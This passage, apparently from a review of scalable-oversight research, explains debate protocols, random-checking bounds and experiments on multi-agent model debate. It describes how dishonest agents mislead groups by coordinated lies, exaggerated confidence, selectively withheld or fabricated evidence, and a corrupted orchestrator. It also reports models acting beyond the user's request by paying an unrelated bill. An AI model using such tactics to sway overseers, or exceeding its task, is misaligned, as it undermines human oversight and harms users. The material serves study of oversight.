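Bob's winning probabilities depend on how Alice plays, so the guarantee is stated for Stackelberg equilibria. In these, Alice, the leader, chooses her strategy knowing that Bob, the follower, will respond to it as well as possible. If she can nearly always answer her own subclaims and keep her arguments stable, she gives the right answer to nearly all questions in every such equilibrium. To approximate this in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

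The two debaters must also know roughly the same things. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plainer account of the protocol, asked in the comments what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that Bob should be a similar model with access to Alice's reasoning or context, which should prevent her from hiding things from him. If Alice were much stronger, she could make arguments that Bob could not counter.

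Barnes, who had worked with Christiano to identify the obfuscation problem, admired the proof but did not think it should change people's minds much about how serious the problem is. The difficulty had been telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and Barnes did not think the protocol solved the original examples. Irving agreed.

Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first is that obfuscated arguments are rare, or that honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in the physics experiments, for example, might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The second is a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would recognise a flawed branch of an argument if there were one. A mathematician often knows at once whether a proposed lemma is plausible, so a long proof need not be obfuscated.

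### Checking at random

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in 2026 for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true, and her conclusion must follow from these answers by a rule that everyone accepted beforehand. Bob can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses immediately, or choose a subclaim at random for the next round. After *d* rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if she answered it correctly.

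Suppose that Alice defends a statistical assumption in a research paper, and everyone agrees to accept it if a majority of the published papers in the field are sound and support it. She says that two thirds of them do. If at most half do, she must have misreported at least one sixth of all the papers (two thirds minus a half), which is a quarter of those she cites. If Bob picks one of her cited papers at random, he therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one that she misreported. With sixteen independent picks, he has about a 99% chance of finding at least one.

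If Alice cites only 50 papers out of 99, Bob has a 1/50 chance of picking the one bad paper that would overturn her majority. He can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses even if all 50 papers are sound. The same calculation gives these figures for other majorities among 99 papers.

| Papers Alice cites | Papers she must have misreported if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds one |
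|---|---|---|
| 50 | at least 1 | at least 2% |
| 55 | at least 6 | at least 11% |
| 60 | at least 11 | at least 18% |
| 66 | at least 17 | at least 26% |
| 80 | at least 31 | at least 39% |

**Fractional block sensitivity** extends this calculation to rules other than majority voting. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that would change the conclusion if Alice's answers to all of them were wrong. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, while keeping the total weight as small as possible. This minimum total is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the *ρ* of prover-estimator debate. When Alice cites 66 papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so Bob gives each cited paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or just under 4.

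Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, so their combined weight is at least 1. The total weight is at most *ρ*, because Bob would otherwise have objected, so his chance of picking a wrong answer is at least 1/*ρ*. He needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he does not need to know which subclaims are false.

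### The cost of several rounds

Arguments usually have more than one level. Suppose the soundness of each of the 99 papers depends on 99 findings, and each finding depends on 99 measurements. Checking everything would take 99<sup>3</sup> judgements, or 970,299. If *ρ* is 4 at every level, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance in each round of staying on a branch that contains an error, and at least a 1/64 chance of reaching an error after three rounds.

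An honest Alice never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. Repeating the debate on the order of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> times gives Bob a fair chance to catch a false claim. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, that is 64 debates, in which Bob catches a false claim about 63% of the time. With 300 debates, he catches it about 99% of the time. Each debate ends with one human judgement, so this takes 300 judgements instead of nearly a million.

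The work required still grows quickly as arguments get deeper. With ten levels, it reaches 4<sup>10</sup>, or more than a million, whereas checking everything would take about 10<sup>20</sup> judgements.

This protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, since they hold for each question instead of on average. Honesty is a **dominant strategy** for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. An honest Alice wins every debate if she can find a stable argument and answer its subclaims, and an honest Bob uses the same strategy against every opponent. In prover-estimator debate, Bob may have to learn a new strategy whenever Alice changes hers. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable and tractable without this dependence.

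### A limit on every such protocol

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. They treat an honest Bob and a judge as a single checker, which sees the complete argument, with all its subclaims, and may question Alice without limit. If every step has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, the checker still needs on the order of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> human judgements to tell a true conclusion from a false one. In the example with *ρ* = 4 and three levels, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 52 judgements.

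To see why, suppose that the checker examines ten of the 50 papers supporting the argument and finds them sound. It would see the same thing if one of the other 40 were bad, which would make the conclusion false. If the bad paper is equally likely to be any of the 50, the checker misses it 80% of the time. The proof constructs a similar case for any argument and any way of checking it, by changing a set of judgements that the checker is unlikely to consult. It assumes that the questions at the bottom of the argument are all different, since otherwise one judgement could settle many of them.

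The limit covers Bob's predictions of human judgement as well as the questions that real people answer. It is therefore compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where a person may check only one step but Bob has gone through all of them. It also fits the finding of Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) that the judge needs to read very little of a debate. The debaters do most of the work.

The limit exists because the checker can learn about a black box's judgement only by examining that judgement. Nothing the checker learns about ten papers rules out a problem with an eleventh, and Alice's explanations don't help, because she could give the same ones whether or not the problem exists.

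Mathematicians can avoid this problem when they know exactly how a computation works. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted adviser can then convince a judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE, without an opponent. The method fails if the computation consults a black box. Applying it to human judgement would require something like the program that produces a person's judgements, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about how people judge would be enough.

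*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reaches a similar limit without a second debater, to avoid relying on two equally able models, one of which has to be truthful. Earlier researchers had shown that a single adviser cannot prove the result of every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the judge has to check them all.

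Chen and colleagues found two exceptions. One is a computation whose result stays the same when a small share of the answers is wrong. If the result would be the same whichever 5% of the answers were wrong, on the order of twenty spot checks are enough. This tolerance for wrong answers is a simpler form of the stability that Li and colleagues require.

The other exception is a black box whose answers follow a polynomial of low degree, a kind of formula that generalises straight lines and parabolas. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points, so a false one almost certainly gives a wrong value at a point chosen at random. If the adviser has limited computing power, the judge therefore needs to consult the black box only once. Developers could encode a database this way, but nobody has such a formula for human judgement.

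### Questions without a stable argument

An argument is unstable if it fails when any one of its many parts is wrong. Step-by-step proofs have this form, as do claims that a program has no security holes, that a plan will work when every stage must succeed, or that a contract has no harmful clause. Claims about narrow majorities are also unstable. Scientific and legal conclusions are often more stable, because many pieces of evidence can support them and a few can be wrong without changing the result.

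Some of what a model knows may have no compact argument to support it. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of translation without human supervision, where a model could know what a sentence in an unfamiliar language means without being able to justify the translation in terms a judge could check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) hope that most questions involve either mathematical claims or claims that rest on uncertain evidence. Debaters could prove the first kind in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and use prover-estimator debate for the second. The contract fits neither kind. A computer can't check it because only human judgement can settle what a clause means, and one bad clause can make the whole contract harmful. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such a contract if Alice can justify every clause in writing and Bob reads it all.

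Chen and colleagues suggest that asking several people the same question, or rephrasing it, can reduce the effect of occasional mistakes. This does not remove errors that most people share, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies as a weak point of debate.

The stability requirement also excludes arguments that ordinary recursive debate handles easily, such as the total of the ledger with 1,024 invoices. Alice's total is right only if her figures for both halves are right, so *ρ* is 2 at each of the ten levels, and random checking takes on the order of 2<sup>10</sup> (1,024) debates, or about one per invoice. But if Bob can add, he finds the wrong invoice in a single debate of ten rounds. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use such knowledge when Bob has it and still protect him when he does not.

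## Updating on evidence compared with counting votes, in theory

The protocols described so far have an outside judge and two competing debaters. In group debate, models read one another's answers and revise their own, with no outside judge and no competition to win. Whether discussion works better than an immediate vote depends mostly on what the models can show one another.

### Five voters, two of them liars

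In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that is still the standard argument for voting. If jurors make their mistakes independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. For example, if each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of a five-person jury is right 68% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury is right about 98% of the time.

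With more than two possible answers, the right one needs only to be more popular than any other for a large vote to be likely to pick it. Choi, Zhu and Li prove a version of this in *Debate or Vote*. If there are four options, and each voter picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, their formula guarantees that a vote of a thousand will pick the right answer at least 99% of the time. Independence matters here too, because five copies of one model that share a misconception are closer to one voter than to five.

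Now suppose that two of the five members always vote for the wrong answer, and the three honest members are each right 60% of the time. The group is right only if all three honest members are, which happens 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A larger group doesn't help if the share of liars stays the same. If honest members are this accurate, the wrong answer tends to win once liars make up more than a sixth of the group.

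Suppose instead that each honest member has a 60% chance of finding a proof that everyone can check, such as clause 92 of the shopkeeper's lease. Only one of them needs to find it, because the others can then read the clause themselves, whatever the liars say. The chance that at least one of the three honest members finds it is 94% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

This comparison isn't quite fair, because a member who has found a proof knows more than one who is merely right 60% of the time. To separate the effect of finding proofs from the effect of showing them, we can suppose that members who find no proof guess between two answers and nobody shows their proof to anyone else. Each honest member is then right 80% of the time.

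| What the members do | Five honest members | Three honest members and two liars |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, each honest member being right 60% of the time | 68% | 22% |
| Look for a proof, guess if they find none, and vote without showing it | 94% | 51% |
| Look for a proof and show it to the group | 99% | 94% |

Showing the proof adds only five points when everyone is honest, but 43 points when two members are lying. If the honest members only said they had found a proof, the liars could say the same, and the group would be back to counting votes. The gain also disappears if the liars can forge a convincing proof or the others can't check a real one, which is the problem obfuscated arguments cause.

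### Interested parties and verifiable facts

Economists have studied the same problem with witnesses who have a stake in the decision. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers a decision maker who depends on such witnesses. They can withhold facts but can't misstate them, because the decision maker can verify whatever they report.

Sometimes a single interested party is enough for others to learn the truth. Suppose each used-car seller has an inspection certificate with a score from 1 to 10 and can choose whether to show it. If buyers assume a car is average when its certificate isn't shown, a seller with a 10 gains by showing it. The average among the remaining cars then falls, so a seller with a 9 gains by showing theirs, and so on down the scale. Buyers can therefore assume that any seller who shows nothing has a 1, but only if they know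 that the certificate exists and that the seller wants a high price.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't always protect a decision maker who lacks this knowledge or doesn't think to be suspicious, but that it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In that case, someone gains by revealing a correcting fact whenever the decision maker leans towards a mistake. A shopkeeper who takes clause 14 at face value is safe if somebody who wants the opposite answer has read clause 92. Two agents who both earn a commission when the shopkeeper signs would offer no such protection, however fiercely they competed for it.

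This is close to the reasoning behind judged debate, which requires enough time to present the facts but doesn't require either debater to be honest by nature. In Kovařík and Carey's building inspection example, the liar won with genuine evidence because the honest side ran out of turns.

### Agreement without shared evidence

People often can't show their evidence, but they can still report their opinions. A doctor, for example, may think a patient looks ill without being able to explain why. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem that implies people should eventually give such reports a lot of weight. Suppose two people start with the same prior probabilities and update them correctly on different evidence. If their resulting probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, and so on, then the two figures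 must be equal.

The theorem holds because another person's opinion is itself evidence. If one doctor puts the chance of an infection at 30% and an equally rational colleague puts it at 80%, each should wonder what the other has seen. The theorem does not apply if they started from different priors, since the gap might then come from their assumptions instead of their evidence. If they learn each other's probabilities by asking, both must also answer honestly.

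Agreement can also leave evidence unused. Suppose two people each toss a coin in private and want to know whether the coins match. Each puts the chance at 50%, so they agree, but they learn nothing by repeating that figure to each other. If one of them shows their coin, the other knows whether the coins match.

*Making Consensus Tractable* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2018) studies how much a group can learn from honest votes alone. In their example, each member of a hiring committee interviews a candidate and forms an independent impression. The members vote, see all the votes, update their beliefs by the rules of probability and vote again. Mossel and Tamuz prove that the committee always ends up unanimous and that each round makes every member more likely to be right. By the second round, the chance that anyone votes wrongly shrinks exponentially as the committee grows.

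In their example, good candidates impress nine out of ten interviewers, and bad ones impress six out of ten. A committee of 100 would give a bad candidate about 60 votes, so a simple majority vote would hire them. But after seeing the count, the members realise that a good candidate would have received about 90 votes, and they reject the candidate in the second round. Repeated voting also lets strong evidence count for more. A member who has seen something decisive keeps voting against everyone else, and the others infer that this member has a very good reason.

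These inferences depend on members voting honestly, so in this example they make the committee easier to manipulate than counting votes would. The committee should conclude that the candidate is good only if at least 78 of the 100 first votes are favorable. Suppose that 15 members want to block a good candidate and vote no regardless of what they think. The other 85 cast only 76 or 77 favorable votes on average, so the committee usually rejects someone a simple majority would have hired. A liar can also imitate the member with decisive evidence by refusing to change their vote.

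### Why exchanging answers may add nothing

Language models may not draw such subtle conclusions. Choi and colleagues model group debate as a simpler kind of updating, in which agents only count one another's answers. An agent's belief works like an urn of colored balls, with one color for each possible answer. The share of balls of a given color is the probability that the agent gives that answer. After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it has read, including its own. (In the full model, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which varies around these shares, and then draws its answer. The overall probability of each answer is the same.)

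Suppose five identical agents each start with three white balls for the right answer and two black balls for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. In the first round, an average of three out of five answers are right. Each agent therefore adds an average of three white balls and two black ones, and its expected share of white balls remains 60%. In any single debate, the share can still change. It rises to 70%, or seven balls out of ten, if four answers are right, and falls to 40% if only one is.

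The general proof uses the same calculation. If an urn holds *n* balls, a share *p* of them white, and the agent reads *N* answers that are each right with probability *p*, the expected new share is (*np* + *Np*) / (*n* + *N*), which equals *p*. A quantity is a **martingale** if its expected next value always equals its current value. An agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers the agent reads. This condition holds for identical agents who all read one another, but it can fail in sparser networks, where some agents see answers that others don't.

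The theorem covers each agent's accuracy, but the accuracy of the final vote can behave differently. In the example, a vote is right 68.3% of the time before any discussion and 66.7% of the time after one round. Each agent is still as accurate as before, but they have all read the same answers, so they are more likely to make the same mistake and a vote corrects fewer errors.

Liars do more damage. If two of the five agents always give the wrong answer and never update, the three honest agents add fewer white balls than they would if all five were honest. The honest agents' expected accuracy falls from 60% to 48% after one round, 42% after two and 37% after three. In a plain vote, the liars would not change the honest agents' answers.

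These results assume that agents learn only which answers the others gave, so an answer with a proof adds one ball, the same as a guess. The theorem therefore shows that exchanging answers doesn't help on average when agents give right answers no more weight than wrong ones. It doesn't show that arguing is useless. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models give right answers more weight.

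### How closely real debates follow the model

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, majority voting averaged 77% accuracy, compared with 74% for the best form of debate and 72% for a single agent. With Llama3.1-8B, voting averaged 72%, the best form of debate 70% and a single agent 62%. Three GPT-4 agents also gained almost nothing from debate on four of the sets. When the Qwen agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate did better than voting on medical questions, by 84% to 82%.

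The researchers also tracked the average accuracy of individual agents, which the model predicts should stay level. It did on several sets of questions. On the medical questions, Qwen agents were right 80% of the time after both one round and five. On formal logic, however, they fell from 49% to 40%. These records also miss the effect of the first exchange, because they begin after it. A Qwen agent working alone got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, while agents who had been through one round got 54%, so the first exchange seems to have lowered accuracy considerably.

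To measure how much accuracy the agents lost by abandoning right answers, the researchers prevented them from changing a right answer once they had given it. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%, compared with 77% for voting. This method requires knowing the right answers, so nobody could use it in practice. A practical substitute, in which agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time, reached 76% at best.

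Some earlier evidence for debate may be an artifact of how researchers extracted the agents' final answers from the text. With one older extraction method, debate appeared to beat voting on school mathematics by 75% to 67%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to state their final answers in a fixed format, voting won by 94% to 89%.

### Giving right answers more weight

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove the opposite, that debate beats an initial majority vote. In their model, each agent estimates which underlying reading of the question, or **latent concept**, best explains what it has read. It starts with a probability for each concept and multiplies this by how likely the question and each response would be if that concept were right. A response that would be very unlikely under the wrong concept therefore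 changes the agent's estimate a lot, whereas in the urn model every answer has the same effect.

The proof assumes that the right concept fits the question best and makes accurate answers more likely than any other concept does. It also assumes that responses are independent once the concept is fixed, and that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the right concept better than any other. Hu and colleagues show that agents that read such a response are more likely to be right in the next round than agents that don't.

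A single right answer may still lose to several wrong ones. Suppose there are two concepts, and an ordinary response is four times as likely under the concept it supports as under the other. One right response and four wrong ones then favor the wrong concept by 64 to 1. But if the right response contains a proof that is 8,000 times as likely to appear when its conclusion is true as when it is false, the five responses favor the right concept by about 31 to 1. So in this model, too, a minority can win if it has evidence that would be hard to produce for a false answer.

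The independence assumption is doubtful when the agents are copies of one model or have read one another's answers. If five copies repeat the same misreading, the formula counts it as five separate observations and multiplies the odds by 1,024 instead of 4. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses a similar model to explain how debate can create echo chambers. Correlated responses can entrench a shared misconception, although diverse ones can strengthen a correct hypothesis.

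In experiments by Hu and colleagues, seven agents judged answers or solved problems for up to ten rounds, with mixed results. Debate beat voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and question set, but often by less than the margin of error. The best result was an improvement from 78% to 82%, and the worst was a fall from 82% to 74%. On one of the sets, debate produced agreement much more reliably than accuracy, and most groups had become either entirely right or entirely wrong by the second round.

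Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, try to reconcile the two theories. They argue that debate is neutral when the agents are alike and exchange information symmetrically, and corrective when something breaks the symmetry, most simply the presence of a correct answer. But a correct answer alone is not enough. In the urn example, 99% of first rounds include at least one, and debate still adds nothing. The other agents must also find the right answer more convincing than the wrong ones. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) explicitly requires that debaters can justify their answers sufficiently and are more persuasive when they are right.

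Yoa and colleagues also use their argument to decide when to debate. In their system, one agent answers alone and consults another only if the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer suggest that it is unsure. An agent that is confidently wrong therefore never consults another. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this method got 87% right with Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 86% for voting and 75% for ordinary debate, and used about a tenth as much text as debate.

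### Diversity and confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the urn model and make two changes to it. First, they generate ten initial answers for each debate and keep five, choosing as many different ones as possible. With Qwen, this raised the share of debates that started with at least one right answer from 79% to 91%.

Choosing initial answers for variety provably helps if a group's chance of success never falls as the number of different answers rises. That is a strong assumption. Suppose that six of ten answers are right and the other four are all different. Choosing for variety leaves one right answer and four wrong ones, so an agent that only counts answers would become less confident in the right one. Variety is most useful when agents can recognise a good answer. In ordinary debates, the link between initial variety and improvement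 was real but very weak, with correlations of 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

In the second change, each agent reports its confidence from 0 to 10, and the others give confident answers more weight. If confident answers are right more often, the expected belief in the right answer now rises from round to round. In the example with five agents who are right 60% of the time, suppose right answers come with a confidence of 8 and wrong ones with 4, and an agent adds 0.8 or 0.4 of a ball for each. After one round, the agent's expected accuracy is about 65%.

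Models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence accurately and to use one another's reports. With both changes, Qwen got 93% of school mathematics problems right, compared with 91% for voting and 85% for ordinary debate. On a set of very hard science questions not used in training, it got 36%, compared with 34% for both voting and ordinary debate. A version trained to combine answers without the confidence reward did worse on most question sets, which suggests that the confidence reports themselves improved accuracy.

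Agents report their own confidence, so a dishonest agent can exaggerate it. If two of the five agents in the example are liars who always report a confidence of 10, the honest agents' expected accuracy after one round is about 50% instead of 65%. Training honest models to report their confidence accurately does not prevent such exaggeration.

### When genuine evidence leads a jury astray

Evidence that everyone can check is harder to fake than confidence, but sharing it can still mislead a group. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models jurors who choose between two options, A and B. More items of evidence support A, so it is the better option. Each juror sees a random selection of the items and prefers the option with more support among them. The jurors vote, and anyone who disagrees with the majority reveals all their evidence for their side. Everyone takes in the new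 items and votes again, until nobody has anything to add.

In their example, five items support A and four support B. Each of three jurors has seen three items. Two of them have seen two for A and one for B, so A wins the first vote. The third juror disagrees and reveals two new items for B. The other two now know of two items for A and three for B, so they switch to B. The group unanimously chooses the worse option, although every item was genuine and every juror sincere. A's supporters did not share their evidence because they were winning and saw no need to speak.

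Bauer and Haret prove that this can be the normal outcome in large groups. Suppose that there are 100 items, 60 for A and 40 for B, and that each juror has seen the same odd number of items, which rules out ties. The result depends on how much they have seen:

- With 39 items or fewer, the first vote is almost certainly right and the final one almost certainly wrong. The supporters of B reveal all 40 of their items between them, and no juror knows of enough items for A to resist.
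- With 41 to 63 items, the group switches to B, but a few jurors have seen more than 40 items for A. They are now the minority, so they reveal what they know, and the group switches back.
- With 69 items or more, most jurors have seen enough evidence for A to keep supporting it throughout.

In very large groups, deliberation can therefore turn nearly certain success into nearly certain failure. Bauer and Haret consider the low range more realistic, since few people study most of the evidence before forming an opinion. In their simulations, groups sometimes did better when the evidence for A was slightly harder to find. A's supporters then started in the minority and had a reason to speak first.

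Unlike Milgrom and Roberts's more careful decision maker, the jurors in this model mistakenly treat the revealed items as a random sample and fail to ask why nobody has offered evidence for A. The rule that only dissenters speak makes this worse. If every juror had to reveal everything they knew before the vote, a large group would almost certainly see all 100 items and choose A. Judged debate addresses the same problem by giving each side an advocate who has a reason to speak even when that side is ahead.

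Bauer and Haret leave strategic behavior out of their model, but a manipulator could use the same rule. A juror who wanted B to win could reveal genuine evidence for B, withhold any evidence for A, and rely on the majority to do the same. Checking each item would not expose the manipulation, because every item would be true.

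## Group debate and voting tested with mistaken or dishonest members

In theory, discussion beats an immediate vote only if members give right answers more weight than wrong ones. The simplest way to test whether real models do this is to count a group's answers before and after discussion. Researchers have done this with honest groups, but tests with dishonest members have tended to omit one of the two counts.

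### Honest members who make mistakes

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten different groups of three, drawn from a strong model (GPT-4o-mini), a middling one (Llama-3.1-8B) and a weak one (Mistral-7B). The groups answered 100 questions on each of three subjects, in five separate runs. Members answered alone, then read one another's reasoning and revised their answers twice. The table gives the accuracy of the majority answer before and after the debate for six of the groups.

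| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 76% → 75% | 81% → 82% | 94% → 94% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 75% → 72% | 83% → 81% | 93% → 93% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62% → 59% | 66% → 59% | 90% → 88% |
| One of each | 67% → 65% | 58% → 63% | 87% → 90% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58% → 50% | 52% → 44% | 83% → 76% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53% → 47% | 40% → 28% | 61% → 65% |

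The immediate vote did better than debate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but the largest exceed it and favor voting. Debate's biggest gain was under 6 points, and its biggest loss was 12. Three copies of Llama also lost 3 to 4 points on every subject by debating, so a weak member isn't the only cause of the losses.

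Wynn and colleagues found that members often gave up a right answer after reading a peer's flawed reasoning, and concluded that the models favor agreement over challenging one another. The instructions to use the others' reasoning as advice and give an updated answer may have encouraged members to change answers that were already right.

One result probably overstates how well voting works. The group with one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral models got 90% of the mathematics problems right before debating, although Mistral alone got 34%. Two members can hardly have agreed on the right answer that often, so in many of these successes all three must have given different answers and the tie-breaking rule must have chosen GPT-4o-mini's.

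### Agreement without persuasion

A debate can make a group unanimous without making it more accurate. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from seven companies whether computer programs were correct. Each model gave a verdict alone, read the other six verdicts with a short excerpt of the reasoning behind each, and decided again. They repeated this for three rounds. (These models were revising their own verdicts, so this is group debate and not a panel judging a debate between others.)

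The seven models were unanimous on 39.5% of the programs before the debate, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three rounds. The accuracy of the majority verdict rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, a difference of two programs out of 291. When a model changed its verdict in the first round, it moved towards the majority of its peers 96% of the time.

The errors that remained after the debate were much harder to spot. The first vote was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the group was wrong about 22 programs and unanimous on all of them. A developer who sent every split decision to a human reviewer would have caught two thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

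The debate also weakened an outside check, which could correct two wrong verdicts before the debate but none after one round. For this check, Shu ran each program on a fifth of its tests and replaced one model's vote with the result. That can change the outcome only when the seven votes split 4 to 3, and few votes were that close after the debate.

To find out what caused the agreement, Shu repeated the first round with different information, on 280 programs.

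| What each model saw before deciding again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First verdicts, for comparison) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts, presented as those of its peers | 78.2% |
| Nothing new, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Its peers' real verdicts, without their reasoning | 89.6% |
| Its peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

Most of the increase came from the model looking again without any peers involved, and the reasoning added only about 4 points. The model changed nearly the same number of verdicts in every version, but the peers' verdicts affected the direction of the changes. Even when the peers' verdicts were random, about 90% of changes moved towards the majority the model saw, a weakness that a dishonest majority could exploit.

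These figures describe the easier programs. Shu had to drop a program whenever any model's reply was unreadable, which left 291 of the original 600, and programs with the closest votes were the most likely to be dropped. Most of the unreadable replies came from one model, and when it is excluded, the other six still went from 55% to 95% unanimity. The excerpts were also at most 400 characters long, which leaves little room for a proof that could change a careful reader's mind. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models respond to opinions than of how they respond to full arguments.

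### Dishonest members

Early evidence suggested that a group that agrees this readily is easy to mislead. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), Amayuelas and colleagues put one dishonest member into debates among three models. Accuracy fell by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points, depending on the question set.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found more resistance. In its main test, five copies of GPT-4o answered 100 factual questions using documents they could search. Each copy read the others' answers and evidence, then revised its own answer once. Another copy of GPT-4o, the orchestrator, then read the final answers and decided the group's answer. The researchers took the questions that the group answered correctly when every member was honest, and measured how many it got wrong when some were not.

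| Dishonest members | All give the same wrong answer | Each chooses its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| Two of five | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| Three of five | 28.3% | 11.3% |

A single dishonest member has nobody to coordinate with, so the gap in the first row must come from chance or from differences in the instructions. Other gaps of that size deserve little weight. The jump to 28.3% is larger and plausible, since three members who back one wrong answer should do more harm than three who back different ones. When the three told different members different stories, they changed only 5.7% of the answers.

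Honest members who started with the right answer rarely gave in, with at most 3.3% switching to a wrong one in any version of the test. Longer debates had little effect, as three coordinated members changed 27% of answers after two rounds and 33% after three. Newer models were far more robust. With GPT-5 in every role, the three changed 6.9% of answers, and with GPT-6 Astra they changed 3.3% (two of 61).

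### Why the two results differ

The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because they use different units. The 28.3% is a share of the questions the group had answered correctly, or 15 out of 53. The test had 100 questions, so accuracy fell by at most 15 points, which is within the range Amayuelas and colleagues reported. One dishonest member in five lowered accuracy by at most 8 points.

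How the group decides also matters. Under majority voting, a group in which three of five members give the same wrong answer is always wrong. In MADBench, such groups were wrong only 28.3% of the time, so the orchestrator must often have overruled the majority. In one case, three members ended up naming *Titanic* as the highest-grossing film, but the orchestrator chose *Avatar* because the evidence for it was better. In another run of the same question, it accepted *Avengers: Endgame* and gave majority agreement as its reason.

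Group size may also explain part of the difference. In a group of three that decides by majority, a dishonest member needs only one other member to give the same wrong answer, whether by mistake or through persuasion, while in a group of five it needs two.

The honest members in MADBench could also search the documents again when someone contradicted them, which made them harder to fool. The liars may not have been very persuasive. Liu and colleagues note that better arguments and evidence might persuade more of the honest members, but leave this for later work.

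Finally, the 3.3% figure may understate the liars' influence. In the *Endgame* case, both honest members began with *Avatar*. After reading the other answers, one called the question inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous. Neither adopted the lie, but the orchestrator then had three confident wrong answers and no firm right one. So a liar can succeed by making honest members doubt themselves. The two experiments differ in several of these ways at once, so their results can't show how much each difference matters.

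### False evidence and harmful actions

Sincere members with false evidence caused more errors than liars did. When Liu and colleagues placed fabricated documents among those that three of the five members could search, the group got 60% of its previously correct answers wrong, about twice as many as with three coordinated liars. A single model with the same documents got roughly 80% wrong. The group's advantage comes partly from the test's design, because two of its members had no fabricated documents.

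The clean documents helped when the orchestrator compared sources. Asked which American experimental physicist won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics, three members answered John Clarke, the name in their fabricated documents, and two answered John Clauser. Nobody changed their answer during the debate. The orchestrator correctly chose Clauser because it found the sources for Clarke unreliable. This fits the theoretical argument that a minority can win if it has evidence to show, and that forged evidence is the greatest threat to that minority.

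Debate was less protective when the models could act as well as answer. In one test, a user asked only for a change of address, and the models came across an unrelated bill. A model working alone read the bill and ignored it. In the group, two of the five members at first recommended paying it. After one round of debate, all five recommended it, including one that had rejected the payment and now called it essential. The orchestrator then sent the money.

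The orchestrator is also a single point of failure. When Liu and colleagues made it dishonest, it changed every answer, whatever the members said. A fixed counting rule doesn't have this weakness, although someone still has to make sure the votes are counted properly.

### Weighting members by their track record

A group of models that answers many questions together can learn which members to trust. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) tested this with groups of ten, three of them dishonest. It compared giving every member equal weight with several ways of using each member's record. One of these, Beta Reputation, keeps a running tally of how good a member's past answers were. The paper's own method, MiniRep, also checks the current answers for quality and signs of manipulation, and limits the combined weight of members that run on the same model.

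The table gives average scores with ten honest members and with three dishonest ones. The scores for recognising emotions give partial credit.

| Task | Equal weights | Beta Reputation | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 59% → 44% | 55% → 54% | 67% → 62% |
| Programming | 80% → 52% | 77% → 74% | 78% → 78% |
| Recognising emotions in text | 36% → 28% | 36% → 35% | 34% → 34% |

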